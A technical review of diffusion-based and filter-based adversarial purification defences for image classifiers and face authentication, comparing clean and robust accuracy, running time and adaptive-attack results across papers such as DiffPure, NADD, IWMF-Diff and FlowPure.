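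The next table shows CIFAR-10 results for the purifiers DiffPure, GDMP, and Lee and Kim's GNS. The attacks used the purifiers' gradients and a budget of 8/255.

| Purifier | Noise level | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Fixed | 89.71% | 47.98% |
| DiffPure | Set by a single score | 92.84% | 47.20% |
| DiffPure | Set by averaged scores | 93.29% | 48.63% |
| GDMP | Fixed | 92.45% | 36.72% |
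| GDMP | Set by a single score | 93.42% | 34.24% |
| GDMP | Set by averaged scores | 94.08% | 40.95% |
| GNS | Fixed | 90.10% | 56.05% |
| GNS | Set by a single score | 93.55% | 55.47% |
| GNS | Set by averaged scores | 93.55% | 56.45% |

A single score, like the one ADP uses, improved clean accuracy every time but slightly lowered robust accuracy. Averaged scores improved both, although for DiffPure and GNS the gains in robust accuracy were within the variation between runs. Sun and colleagues used only 512 images because the attacks are slow. The gains in clean accuracy are smaller than the 9.6 points reported for ADP, partly because these purifiers reduced clean accuracy less to begin with.

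These are better tests than ADP's, since the attacker knew how the system set the noise level and recalculated it at every step. But the attacker aimed only to cause a wrong label, not to lower the score, so the tests don't show how well the method would resist an attack designed to get less noise. The method also increased the time DiffPure took to purify one image, from 3.9 to 4.5 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 9.0 to 14.4 seconds on the larger photographs of ImageNet.

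## What diffusion purifiers cost when they run on every image

Weili Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure in 2022 in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It has no detector and purifies every image at the same strength. In the tests below, it lowered clean accuracy by about 6 to 20 points and made classification nearly 200 times slower. Later attacks showed that it was much less robust than it first appeared.

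### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure uses a ready-made model of this kind, but starts partway through the process, from the image it has to purify. It takes three steps:

1. It adds noise up to a chosen time t\*, on a scale where 0 means no noise and 1 means nothing but noise. The result is √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · z, where xₐ is the input, z is Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t\* rises.
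2. It runs the denoising process from t\* back to 0 in steps of 0.001. At each step, a network estimates the score, which the score-based predecessor ADP also used, and the system moves the image in that direction and adds a little fresh noise.
3. It passes the result to the classifier.

For the usual CIFAR-10 attack, Nie and colleagues set t\* to 0.1, which means 100 denoising steps. With these models' usual noise schedule, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.17 on the [0,1] scale, somewhat less than ADP's 0.25.

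Two theorems in the paper pull in opposite directions. The first proves that adding noise always brings the distribution of attacked images closer to the distribution of clean ones. The second limits how far the purified image x̂ can be from the clean image x. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂,

where δ is the attacker's perturbation, γ grows with t\*, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The last two terms increase with the noise, so the designer has a reason to keep t\* small. But this is only an upper limit, and it is never lower than ‖δ‖. It therefore doesn't prove that purification brings an attacked image any closer to the original.

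### The results of 2022

With DiffPure, a classifier labelled 89.02% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 70.64% of images attacked with AutoAttack at 8/255. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same size that used no extra training data had a robust accuracy of 65.24%. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 with DiffPure labelled 67.79% of clean images correctly, and 40.93% of images attacked at 4/255. An attack that didn't account for the purifier had almost no effect, leaving robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 89.58%.

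DiffPure also handled different kinds of attack. With t\* at 0.125, its robust accuracy was 70.0% against an L-infinity attack and 55.0% against one that slightly warps the image. A classifier trained to resist the L-infinity attack scored 4.8% against the warping. Better attacks have since lowered several of these robust accuracies, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but they explain why so much later work builds on DiffPure.

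On one V100 graphics processor, classifying a CIFAR-10 image took 0.055 seconds without DiffPure and 10.56 seconds with it. At those speeds, a million images would take about 15 hours without DiffPure and 122 days with it. An ImageNet photograph took 17.14 seconds with DiffPure and t\* at 0.15. The time grows in proportion to t\*, so heavier purification is slower. Nie and colleagues themselves thought the method too slow for real-time use.

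### Why a larger perturbation needs more noise

The effect of the noise is easiest to see with a single image. Suppose a purifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ either to a clean image or to its attacked version. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how different the two noisy versions are, and for Gaussian noise it is

‖δ‖² / (2σ²).

On CIFAR-10, a perturbation budget of 8/255 allows an L2 norm of up to 1.74. At that maximum and ADP's noise level of 0.25, the divergence is 1.74² / (2 × 0.25²), or 24.2 nats. Doubling the perturbation quadruples the divergence, so the purifier has to double the noise to bring it back to 24.2 nats.

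| Budget | Largest L2 size | Divergence at noise 0.25 | Noise needed for 24.2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 24.2 nats | 0.25 |
| 16/255 | 3.48 | 96.8 nats | 0.50 |
| 32/255 | 6.96 | 387 nats | 1.00 |
| 64/255 | 13.9 | 1,548 nats | 2.00 |

A noise level of 1.00 is as large as the whole range from black to white. A person can still recognise the object in an image with a perturbation of 64/255, but a purifier that added noise of 2.00 would have to generate most of the detail from scratch. The designer can either leave much of a large perturbation in place or destroy much of the picture.

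Nie and colleagues faced this trade-off with photographs of faces, where they allowed perturbations of up to 16/255 and raised t\* to 0.4 or 0.5. For a classifier that decides whether a person is smiling, increasing t\* from 0.4 to 0.5 raised robust accuracy from 55.73% to 59.12% but lowered clean accuracy from 89.78% to 87.62%.

Even a divergence of 24.2 nats does not hide the attack. Given both the clean and the attacked image, someone guessing which one the purifier had added noise to would be wrong only about once in 4,000 tries. At DiffPure's lower noise level, the divergence is about 52 nats, and reducing it to 1 nat would take noise of about 1.23. Masking alone therefore does not explain why the noise works. The denoiser may fail to rebuild a perturbation even when traces of it remain, or the randomness may spoil the attacker's calculations.

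### Purified images move away from the originals

Liu and Wei (2025), in *How Do Diffusion Models Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, found that purification moved attacked images further from the originals, contrary to the common belief that it moves them back. In one of their CIFAR-10 tests, the average L2 distance from the clean image rose from 1.15 before purification to 3.08 after it. The largest change to any value rose from 0.031, the attacker's limit, to 0.27. They found the same pattern on ImageNet, with several attacks, and even when they ran only the denoising step.

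The purifier changed the pictures more than the attacker had, as measured by both distance and structural similarity to the clean image. Structural similarity fell from about 0.96 to between 0.80 and 0.87. A large distance alone can be harmless, since shifting a picture sideways by a single pixel also produces a large distance.

Most of the movement came from the purifier's own randomness. Liu and Wei purified many slightly altered versions of one image. When all the versions were purified with the same random draws, their average distance from their centre shrank from 1.00 to 0.24. With fresh draws each time, it grew to 3.28. For any given set of draws, then, the purifier moves an image to a new position and gathers its neighbours around it. Liu and Wei call the purified clean image the "anchor point". The defence works if the classifier labels the anchor point correctly and the attacked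 image lands close enough to it to get the same label.

The purifier shrank random changes to an image to about 23% of their original size, but perturbations from successful attacks kept about 99% of theirs. It shrank changes along more than 90% of directions to less than a quarter of their size, but enlarged changes along 1.3% of directions. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, that is about 40 directions, and a good attack can search for them.

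To measure how much the randomness contributes, Liu and Wei let the attacker know the random draws in advance. Robust accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 71.9% for the same attack against unpredictable draws and 59.3% when the attacker averaged over many draws. This suggests that about two-thirds of the robustness against the basic attack came from unpredictability. A real attacker would not normally know the draws, so 23.7% is not a forecast of how DiffPure would perform in use. Nie and colleagues had similarly found that making the denoising step deterministic lowered robust accuracy from 70.64% to 39.86%, while clean accuracy rose slightly.

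Liu and Wei suggest choosing purifiers that strongly compress the space around each image and still put the anchor point in the right class. In their tests, a purifier that skipped the initial noise and ran 200 denoising steps scored 46.5% against the attacker who knew the random draws. They did not build a new system on this principle, and they warn that very long chains of steps can make a purifier look stronger by making the attacker's calculations inaccurate.

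### Lost objects and textures

Purification also moves a benign image to an anchor point, and if the classifier gives that point a different label, the result is a harmful false purification. *Adversarial Purification via Super-Resolution and Diffusion* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from clean ImageNet photographs. Diffusion removed the main object from one photograph, which changed the classifier's label from "bubble" to "obelisk", and altered the texture of another, which changed the label from "terrapin" to "mud turtle". With a ResNet-50 classifier, purification lowered clean accuracy from 76.13% to 67.79%.

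Their remedy, PuriFlow, enlarges the image with a super-resolution network, which fills in plausible detail, and then shrinks it back to its original size before adding noise and running the diffusion model. Park and colleagues found that super-resolution was better than diffusion at restoring the fine features that a classifier's early layers respond to, but worse at removing attacks. Using both raised clean accuracy to 71.68% and robust accuracy against AutoAttack from 40.93% to 52.92%. The extra step took about a hundredth of a second.

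The gain on clean images may have little to do with super-resolution, because PuriFlow also added less noise than DiffPure in that comparison (t\* was 0.13 for PuriFlow and 0.15 for DiffPure). When both ran at 0.01, adding super-resolution lowered clean accuracy from 74.52% to 74.05% but raised robust accuracy against a preprocessor-blind attack from 38.87% to 49.92%. Super-resolution most likely helps indirectly, by removing part of the attack so that the designer can use less noise and damage the image less.

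### Purification error

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "purification error" when the denoised image ends up in the wrong class. In its example, the data cluster around 1 and −1. A value starts near 1, noise moves it towards the middle, and denoising takes it to −1.

Even a perfect diffusion model makes this error. Suppose every clean value is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the purifier picks one at random according to how likely each is, given the noisy value. It turns a 1 into a −1 about 3% of the time with noise of 0.5, and about 22% of the time with noise of 1.0. Doubling the noise to deal with a perturbation twice as large can therefore multiply the errors on benign inputs several times.

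Nguyen and colleagues' system, also called NADD, adds far more noise than DiffPure but then steers the image back towards the input. Each early denoising step combines the diffusion model's own update with a move towards a target, which is the input plus a random change with an L2 size between 0.75 and 1.0. The purified image should then be close enough to the input to keep its content but far enough away to lose the attack. The steering stops before the last steps. When Nguyen and colleagues let it run to the end, the purifier rebuilt the perturbation and robust accuracy was close to zero. Stopping it too early lowered clean accuracy. The designer still has to balance preserving the image against removing the attack, by choosing both how much noise to add and when to stop steering.

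On ImageNet, NADD had a clean accuracy of 76.23% and a robust accuracy of 44.23%, compared with 71.48% and 38.71% for DiffPure. NADD took 1.08 seconds per image on an H100 processor, while DiffPure took 4.13 seconds. A purifier by Lee and Kim that runs the diffusion process eight times took 47 seconds. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy hardly changed, but robust accuracy against a strong attack through the purifier rose from 46.84% to 59.52%.

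Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet comparison leaves out the undefended classifier, so it is unclear how much accuracy NADD still loses on benign images. If that classifier scored 76.13%, as in Park and colleagues' tests, NADD lost no accuracy, which would be surprising. Newer versions of ResNet-50 score about 81%, which would make the loss nearly 5 points. The steering also weakens the case for heavy noise. It keeps feeding the attacked image back into the process, so even a very high noise level does not hide the perturbation. Nguyen and colleagues call for tests by attackers who tailor their perturbations to the correction step.

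### Sensitivity to colour

Ordinary image processing can make this damage worse. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, recoloured ImageNet photographs to match the colour styles of 20 other pictures. Accuracy fell about twice as far with diffusion purifiers as with their own non-diffusion purifier. Nie and colleagues had already listed sensitivity to colour as one of DiffPure's two main limitations.

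Chen and Lu blame a difference in training. Developers often train classifiers on pictures with altered colours, rotations and other changes so that the classifiers learn to ignore such changes. They usually avoid this with diffusion models, which would learn to generate unnatural pictures. A classifier may therefore recognise a cat with an odd tint, but the purifier treats the tint as an error and may remove useful detail along with it.

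Chen and Lu's purifier, MAEP, is a masked autoencoder. During training, they hide half of an attacked image, and the network learns to produce the whole clean image from the visible half. In use, it receives the whole input. When the purifiers ran on clean ImageNet photographs, MAEP's outputs had a structural similarity of 0.93 to the originals, compared with 0.73 for DiffPure's. MAEP also transferred well between datasets. A version trained only on the tiny images of CIFAR-10 still had a clean accuracy of 77.84% on ImageNet.

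The table compares clean accuracy under each remedy. The three sets of ImageNet tests used different versions of the classifier, so the rows are more useful for seeing how much accuracy each remedy loses than for ranking the remedies.

| Dataset and remedy | No purifier | DiffPure | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, super-resolution first (PuriFlow) | 76.13% | 67.79% | 71.68% |
| ImageNet, heavy noise with steering (NADD) | – | 71.48% | 76.23% |
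| ImageNet, masked autoencoder (MAEP) | 80.85% | 70.01% | 77.97% |
| CIFAR-100, masked autoencoder (MAEP) | 81.66% | 61.98% | 73.67% |

DiffPure lost nearly 20 points on CIFAR-100, about three times what it lost on CIFAR-10 in the same study. ADP also lost more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so a small change to an image is more likely to move it into another class.

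MAEP looks like the best remedy for benign images, but Chen and Lu tested it only against preprocessor-blind attacks, so its robust accuracy of 73.94% on ImageNet can't be compared with the results for PuriFlow and NADD. Like FaceGuard's purifier, MAEP's network has no random steps, so an informed attacker may find it easy to beat.

Chen and Lu ran DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100, and robust accuracy fell from 89.45% to 69.00%. They see this as evidence that diffusion purifiers transfer badly. But clean accuracy rose from 89.58% to 94.50%, almost as high as with no purifier, and a badly matched purifier should damage clean images more. Lighter purification would raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy, so the settings may have differed.

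These remedies are meant to make purification gentle enough to run on every image, and none of them uses a detector. FlowPure has the same aim and learns to leave benign images unchanged.

### How robust accuracy fell

DiffPure's original robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64%, but it was lower in later tests. The original attack approximated the gradients through the denoising steps, because calculating them exactly needed too much memory. Lee and Kim used a more accurate method and measured 46.84%. Park and colleagues tested DiffPure with a larger classifier against DiffAttack, which was designed for diffusion purifiers, and measured 45.31%. On ImageNet, DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 28.13% and PuriFlow's to 43.75%.

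In *DiffBreak* (NeurIPS 2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu argued that two further problems had made diffusion purifiers look stronger than they were. The first was faulty gradients. In some earlier code, for example, the backward calculation used slightly different time steps from the purification it was supposed to trace. With these errors corrected, standard attacks did better than ones designed for diffusion purifiers. Kassis and colleagues explain that the diffusion model is itself a neural network, so an attack with accurate gradients through the whole system can steer the purifier into producing an image that the classifier gets wrong.

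The second problem was that earlier tests purified each attacked image only once, which ignored attackers who submit the same image repeatedly. Kassis and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications led to a wrong label. They modeled this on a login system that blocks users after about ten attempts. Robust accuracy fell below 17.19%.

They propose a majority vote as a better way to use the purifier. The system purifies several copies of the image with different random draws, classifies each one and returns the most common label. Suppose there are two possible labels and 11 copies. If each copy has a 10% chance of getting the wrong label, the vote is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, so the attacker gains very little from repeated submission. But if the attacker can raise that chance to 60%, voting increases the error rate to about 75%. Voting should also help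 with benign images that the purifier only sometimes damages, though 11 copies need 11 times the computing.

Kassis and colleagues found that voting gave partial protection against attacks with the usual limits on size, but perturbations that change neighbouring pixels together defeated the purifiers even with a vote. Averaging helps explain why smooth changes survive. Over a block of 8 by 8 pixels, independent noise of 0.25 averages out to about 0.03, or roughly 8/255, while a perturbation that shifts the whole block by 8/255 keeps its full size. Smooth perturbations can also be hard to detect, as in the web-page study described earlier.

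### Blur, warping and patches

Diffusion purifiers treat an attack as something added to the image, but attackers can also blur a picture, warp it or cover part of it with a patch. They could do this physically, with a film over a camera lens or a printed sticker. A warp that a person hardly notices can change an image by a very large L2 distance. If a slight warp changed a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of 5, for example, the purifier would need noise of about 0.72 to reduce the divergence to 24.2 nats. That much noise would probably remove the picture's content as well.

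Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, describe the attacked image as xₐ = f(x, θ), where x is the hidden clean image and θ describes what the attacker did to it. For blur, θ is the pattern that spreads each pixel over its neighbours. For warping, it is a map of how far each pixel moved, and for a patch it is the patch's content, position and size. Their purifier searches for the x and θ that maximise

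log p(x) + log p(θ) + log p(xₐ | x, θ).

The first term uses a diffusion model to favour natural-looking images. The second favours small changes, and the third requires the blurred, warped or patched version of x to match the input. The search starts with x equal to the input and θ set to "no change", then adjusts x and θ in turn. For a benign image, the second term should keep θ close to its starting value, which gives some protection against false purification.

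On GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs, NAPPure's robust accuracy averaged 70.8% over these attacks, compared with 43.2% for ordinary diffusion purification and 33.8% for adversarial training. NAPPure also handles ordinary added perturbations, which are the special case where f adds θ to x.

However, Nan and colleagues assume that the defender already knows the type of attack, though not its details. A blurred sign needs a different f from one with a sticker on it. The method can combine several types in one f, but each adds unknowns to the search. Without a combined f, an operator who did not know what to expect would first have to work out whether someone had blurred, warped or covered the picture, which is harder than an ordinary detector's task.

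## How a mean filter and diffusion protect face authentication

Diffusion purifiers hide an attack under random noise. In *Iterative Window Mean Filter*, Hanrui Wang and colleagues (2024) average neighbouring pixels first, so that the attacker's changes partly cancel out. They tested two face authentication systems that purify every image. IWMF uses the filter alone, and IWMF-Diff adds noise and a diffusion model after it. Both defended better than DiffPure against large perturbations, but attackers who knew about IWMF-Diff still got past it 77% of the time. The paper's brief case against detectors is weaker than its case for the filter.

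### Averaging on a small grid

An ordinary mean filter replaces each pixel with the average of the pixels around it. IWMF instead picks a 3-by-3 window at a random position and replaces all nine values with their average. It then picks another window, so later windows average values that earlier ones have already smoothed. It treats each colour channel separately.

Suppose a patch of skin has the value 9 everywhere, and an attacker alternately adds and subtracts 1. The table shows three rows and four columns of the patch. The first window covers the left three columns and the second covers the right three.

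| Attacked pixels | After the first window | After the second window |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 10, 8 | 9.11, 9.11, 9.11, 8 | 9.11, 8.96, 8.96, 8.96 |
| 8, 10, 8, 10 | 9.11, 9.11, 9.11, 10 | 9.11, 8.96, 8.96, 8.96 |
| 10, 8, 10, 8 | 9.11, 9.11, 9.11, 8 | 9.11, 8.96, 8.96, 8.96 |

The first window holds five 10s and four 8s, which average 82/9, or 9.11. The second holds six of those 9.11s, one 10 and two 8s, which average 8.96.

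Wang and colleagues use a similar example to show the effect on a recognition network, whose first layer adds up small groups of pixels. If this layer adds the four corners and the centre of the left-hand window, it gets 45 from the clean patch, 50 from the attacked one, and 45.1 after filtering.

Because the filter only averages, it removes the same share of a given pattern however strong the pattern is. If the attacker had added and subtracted 3, the filter would have left three times as much behind. The filter also doesn't remove a perturbation that shifts a whole area by the same amount. If the attacker had raised all 12 values to 10, they would have stayed at 10.

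Averaging also blurs genuine detail. A window across an edge, with six pixels at 0 and three at 90, becomes nine pixels at 30. Wang and colleagues argue that enough of the edge survives for recognition, because each averaging step spreads a pixel's value only to its neighbours.

The designer controls the strength through λ, the number of windows per pixel. At λ = 0.25, a photograph of 112 by 112 pixels gets 3,136 windows in each colour channel, and each value falls inside 2.25 of them on average. With random positions, about a tenth of the values would fall outside every window, so the paper's claim that every pixel changes at least once when 9λ is above 2 holds only on average.

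### Restoring the filtered face

IWMF-Diff filters the face at λ = 0.25, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, and passes the result to DDRM, a diffusion model for restoring damaged pictures. Wang and colleagues used a ready-made version trained on CelebA faces. As DDRM removes the noise, it also pulls the picture towards the noisy filtered face, less strongly at each step. NADD steers in a similar way, but towards the attacked input, which still contains the full attack, while the noisy filtered face has already lost part of it.

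The noise is necessary because the diffusion model has learned to remove Gaussian noise and cannot properly restore a picture that is only blurred. Wang and colleagues compared versions of the defense by their equal error rate, counting successful attacks by SGADV, a method designed for faces, as false accepts. The rate was 6.36% with the filter alone, 6.34% with the filter and diffusion but no noise, and 3.22% with all three, compared with 5.00% for DiffPure.

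The type of filter and its window size both matter a good deal. An ordinary mean filter scored 33.40%, and enlarging IWMF-Diff's windows from three pixels to five raised its rate to 20.86%.

### Rejected users and accepted impersonators

FaceGuard's tests covered only obfuscation, whereas Wang and colleagues mainly tested impersonation. For each test they made 500 attacked photographs of 50 people from LFW. They protected two recognition models, InsightFace and FaceNet, and purified the photograph presented at login but not the one on file.

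The paper describes the attacks in the next table as white-box, but they were preprocessor-blind. They could change each pixel value by at most 0.03, or about 8/255. APGD is a many-step attack that adjusts its own step size, and PIN is a purifier based on an autoencoder.

| InsightFace with | Legitimate users rejected | SGADV accepted | One-step attack accepted | APGD accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
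| No defence | 0.28% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PIN | 17.60% | 16.4% | 18.4% | 24.2% |
| DiffPure | 5.00% | 5.0% | 32.8% | 17.4% |
| IWMF | 6.36% | 6.2% | 16.2% | 9.2% |
| IWMF-Diff | 3.22% | 3.2% | 15.6% | 6.6% |

IWMF-Diff let in 16 of the 500 SGADV photographs and DiffPure let in 25, a gap that could be partly chance. When the thresholds were adjusted so that both systems rejected 5% of legitimate users, IWMF-Diff let in 5 and DiffPure still let in 25. The results for FaceNet were similar, with IWMF-Diff rejecting 3.80% of legitimate users and DiffPure 5.06%.

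Against four black-box attacks, the filter did better without diffusion. IWMF accepted 1.2% to 6.3% of the attack photographs, compared with 10.9% to 33.0% for IWMF-Diff and 29.7% to 41.7% for DiffPure. Much of IWMF's advantage over IWMF-Diff comes from the higher λ and stricter threshold it used in this test.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether an attacked photograph still matched the person it showed, which matters more for a watch list than for a login. Without a defence, InsightFace failed to match 95.2% of the APGD photographs to the right person. IWMF-Diff reduced the failure rate to 9.2%, and DiffPure reduced it to 30.1%.

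### How much of the protection comes from the threshold

The defended systems in the table purify every face, and they also require a closer match than the undefended system does. To separate the effects of purification and the stricter threshold, Wang and colleagues ran every system at the undefended system's threshold, with λ at 0.25 for both versions of the filter. DI²-FGSM is one of the black-box attacks.

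| At the same threshold | Legitimate users rejected | SGADV accepted | DI²-FGSM accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.28% | 100% | 95.0% |
| DiffPure | 0.38% | 69.4% | 94.8% |
| IWMF | 0.78% | 64.6% | 43.3% |
| IWMF-Diff | 1.44% | 8.6% | 44.3% |

DiffPure's purification raised the false rejection rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Nearly all of its 5% false rejection rate came from the stricter threshold, as did most of its protection, which Wang and colleagues point out. For IWMF-Diff, purification added 1.16 points and the stricter threshold added another 1.78.

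These figures also count against the paper's claim that diffusion restores the accuracy on genuine faces that the filter takes away. At the same threshold and λ, adding noise and diffusion nearly doubled the false rejections, from 0.78% to 1.44%. But they weakened SGADV enough that the operator could set a more lenient threshold than with the filter alone, which reduced false rejections.

Without the defense, InsightFace's threshold is set so that it rejects 0.28% of legitimate users and accepts 0.28% of ordinary impostors, who present their own unaltered faces. With IWMF-Diff, the threshold that equalizes these two error rates puts each at 0.72%. At that threshold, 18.6% of SGADV attacks and 50.8% of one-step attacks succeeded.

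An operator who has never seen the attacks should expect results closer to these than to the 3.2% and 15.6% in the first table. Wang and colleagues assume a defender with no advance knowledge of the attack, but for that table they chose the thresholds and filter settings that worked best against SGADV.

### When the perturbation grows

Wang and colleagues criticize diffusion purifiers for using a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, which may be too little to conceal a large perturbation. To choose the right amount, the defender would have to know the size of the attack beforehand. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that a perturbation twice as large needs twice as much noise. The mean filter is meant to help because averaging cancels positive and negative changes of any size.

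They tested this by changing the limit on APGD while leaving each defence as it was.

| Limit on each pixel value | DiffPure accepted | IWMF accepted | IWMF-Diff accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 0.03 | 17.4% | 9.2% | 6.6% |
| 0.06 | 92.8% | 42.8% | 37.2% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 86.2% | 95.0% |

The results support the complaint about DiffPure. Doubling the perturbation took it from a partial defence to almost none, while the systems with the filter still stopped more than half of the attacks. But the results contradict a caption in the paper, which states that the filter's protection grows stronger with the perturbation. Doubling the limit multiplied successful attacks on IWMF-Diff by more than five, as expected of a filter that leaves a fixed share of each perturbation behind. IWMF-Diff also has a fixed λ, noise level and threshold, so it too must be tuned to the size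 of the attack, though less precisely.

A limit of 1.00 lets the attacker change any pixel to any value, so the attacker could replace the whole photograph with a picture of the victim. No purifier could be expected to undo that, and a perturbation detector would probably miss it because the substitute would be a genuine face.

### Attackers who know about the filter

Wang and colleagues adapted the SGADV attack to each defence. The adapted attack got past DiffPure 99.4% of the time, IWMF 80.4% and IWMF-Diff 77.4%. On FaceNet, it got past IWMF-Diff 77.8% of the time. They present this as better resistance to adaptive attacks, and it is better than DiffPure's, but a login that admits about three out of four impersonators who know its defence is not secure.

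Much of the limited resistance to the attack comes from choosing windows at random. Without this randomness, the attack succeeded 98.8% of the time against IWMF and 92.0% of the time against IWMF-Diff.

A stronger attack would probably do even better. This one used the BPDA shortcut, which, according to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, works better against simple filters than against diffusion. The 80.4% for the filter alone is therefore probably closer to the truth than the 77.4% for IWMF-Diff. But the shortcut beat DiffPure almost every time here, so it must have had some effect against diffusion. The attack also used only one random draw per step, and averaging over many would have given it a steadier direction.

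Another test did average over the random draws, using APGD with EOT, and only 5.0% of its photographs got past IWMF-Diff. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the randomness protects the system, but it is likelier that the averaged attack was badly adapted to the purifier. Ordinary APGD, without the averaging, got 6.6% of its photographs through, and the rewritten SGADV got 77.4% through.

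The experiments do not cover repeated submission, which matters for a system that draws new random windows at every login. If a blind SGADV photograph had an independent 3.2% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 28% of the time. The real figure could be lower, since some photographs may fail on every attempt.

### Running time

On a single photograph, the filter took 0.36 seconds, DiffPure 3.41 and IWMF-Diff 3.79. For a batch of 500, the filter took 0.37 seconds in total and IWMF-Diff about 459, so diffusion accounts for nearly all of IWMF-Diff's running time. Wang and colleagues recommend the filter alone for real-time use and IWMF-Diff where security matters most. By their figures, IWMF-Diff adds nearly four seconds to a login and gains only three points against the adaptive attack.

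### The argument about detectors

Wang and colleagues make three criticisms of detectors. Developers usually train detectors on particular attacks, so the detectors struggle with others. Detectors also only sort inputs into attacked and not attacked. Finally, attackers can evade them, and the paper cites Carlini and Wagner's tests of ten detectors as evidence. Wang and colleagues conclude that a defence must use fixed settings that work in general, because the defender cannot know what attack is coming. Their systems purify genuine and attacked faces alike.

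In the main text, the paper does not consider pairing a detector with a purifier, or name any use that would call for one. It treats false rejection as a reason to build a gentler purifier and never mentions letting benign faces skip purification. It does not discuss brute-force attacks by name, although the test with a limit of 1.00 amounts to one. It calls that setting impractical in real attacks and notes that people can see large perturbations more easily, but this is little help at an unattended login.

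The first criticism applies to many detectors but not all. The FaceGuard detector built by Deb and colleagues caught nearly every face altered by attacks it had not trained on. The second matters little in authentication, where refusing an attacked photograph is enough. A detector could be most useful against the larger perturbations, where IWMF-Diff on its own let in 37.2%. The third criticism is correct, but it also applies to IWMF-Diff, given an attack success rate of 77.4%.

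The paper's numbers allow a rough estimate of what a detector would gain by avoiding needless purification. Suppose it sent unflagged faces straight to InsightFace at its ordinary threshold and left the rest to IWMF-Diff. With few false alarms, rejections of legitimate users would fall from 3.22% to slightly more than 0.28%, or about one fewer rejection per 34 legitimate logins, and most users would avoid the four-second wait. But undefended InsightFace accepted every SGADV photograph, so if the detector missed 3.3% of them, the attack's success rate would double from 3.2% to 6.4%. Purifying only flagged faces would therefore require a very good detector, even against attackers who did not know it was there.

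The filter itself might provide a detector. Wang and colleagues found that filtering sharply lowers an attacked photograph's similarity to its target, while a genuine face can stay above the match threshold even when a person can no longer recognise it. They treat this as a puzzle about how networks process faces. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* already uses the same kind of change in the match score to detect attacks on voice recordings. A version for faces would probably do much worse against the adaptive attack, because those photographs are designed to match the victim after purification. If they also matched before purification, the score would hardly change.

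## Whether a purifier can learn to leave benign inputs alone

A purifier that left benign inputs unchanged would not need a detector to protect them. Collaert and colleagues trained FlowPure, an image purifier, on perturbations of every size from almost zero upwards, to teach it to change images no more than necessary. MalPurifier, an older system for Android apps, was trained on slightly altered benign apps for a similar reason. FlowPure's best versions lost no accuracy on clean images but failed against some attacks not used in their training. With MalPurifier, a malware classifier flagged five to seven times as many benign apps as it did without it.

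### The path from an attacked image to a clean one

FlowPure is a continuous normalizing flow, a neural network that moves an input along a path in small steps. To train it, Collaert and colleagues attacked clean images and paired each attacked image x₀ with its original x₁. They drew a straight line between the two, on which the point at time t is

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁,

and trained the network v to minimise

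‖v(xₜ, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖².

The network therefore learns the velocity that would carry the attacked image to the clean one between t = 0 and t = 1. To purify an input, it moves the image in ten equal time steps, estimating the velocity again before each one.

Suppose an attacker raises a pixel value from 0.50 to 0.53. The correct velocity is −0.03, so each step should lower the value by 0.003. For a clean image the correct velocity is zero, so the purifier should return it unchanged. Collaert and colleagues drew the size of each training attack at random from 0 to 0.05 (about 13/255), so some training pairs were almost identical. DiffPure, by contrast, adds the same amount of noise to every image.

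Two deterministic versions train on attacks, one on PGD (projected gradient descent), the standard many-step attack, and the other on the Carlini-Wagner attack. A third, stochastic version never trains on attacks. Its network learns to turn random noise into natural images, and purification starts from a mix of 85% input and 15% noise. Before each of its ten steps, it adds enough fresh noise to raise the noise's share by half, for example from 15% to 22.5%, which makes its path hard for an attacker to predict. This version resembles DiffPure and cannot leave a benign image unchanged.

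### Accuracy under blind and adaptive attacks

The table includes two adaptive attacks with a budget of 8/255. BPDA approximates the purifier's gradients. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that averaging over all of a purifier's random draws gives an attacker poor directions, so its attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to defeat. Where a cell has two figures, the first is the average accuracy over ten submissions, and the second is the share of images classified correctly in all ten.

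| System on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Blind PGD | Blind Carlini-Wagner | BPDA | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 95.81% | 0.04% | 0.00% | – | – |
| FlowPure, trained on PGD | 96.00% | 92.23% | 91.45% | 13.34% | 1.17% |
| FlowPure, trained on Carlini-Wagner | 95.96% | 87.33% | 94.36% | 23.43% | 1.11% |
| FlowPure, stochastic | 89.60% / 74.59% | 88.81% / 72.79% | 89.44% / 74.31% | 73.95% / 46.09% | 43.12% / 21.87% |
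| DiffPure | 89.99% / 73.69% | 89.10% / 72.25% | 89.82% / 73.76% | 71.74% / 41.40% | 40.64% / 17.70% |

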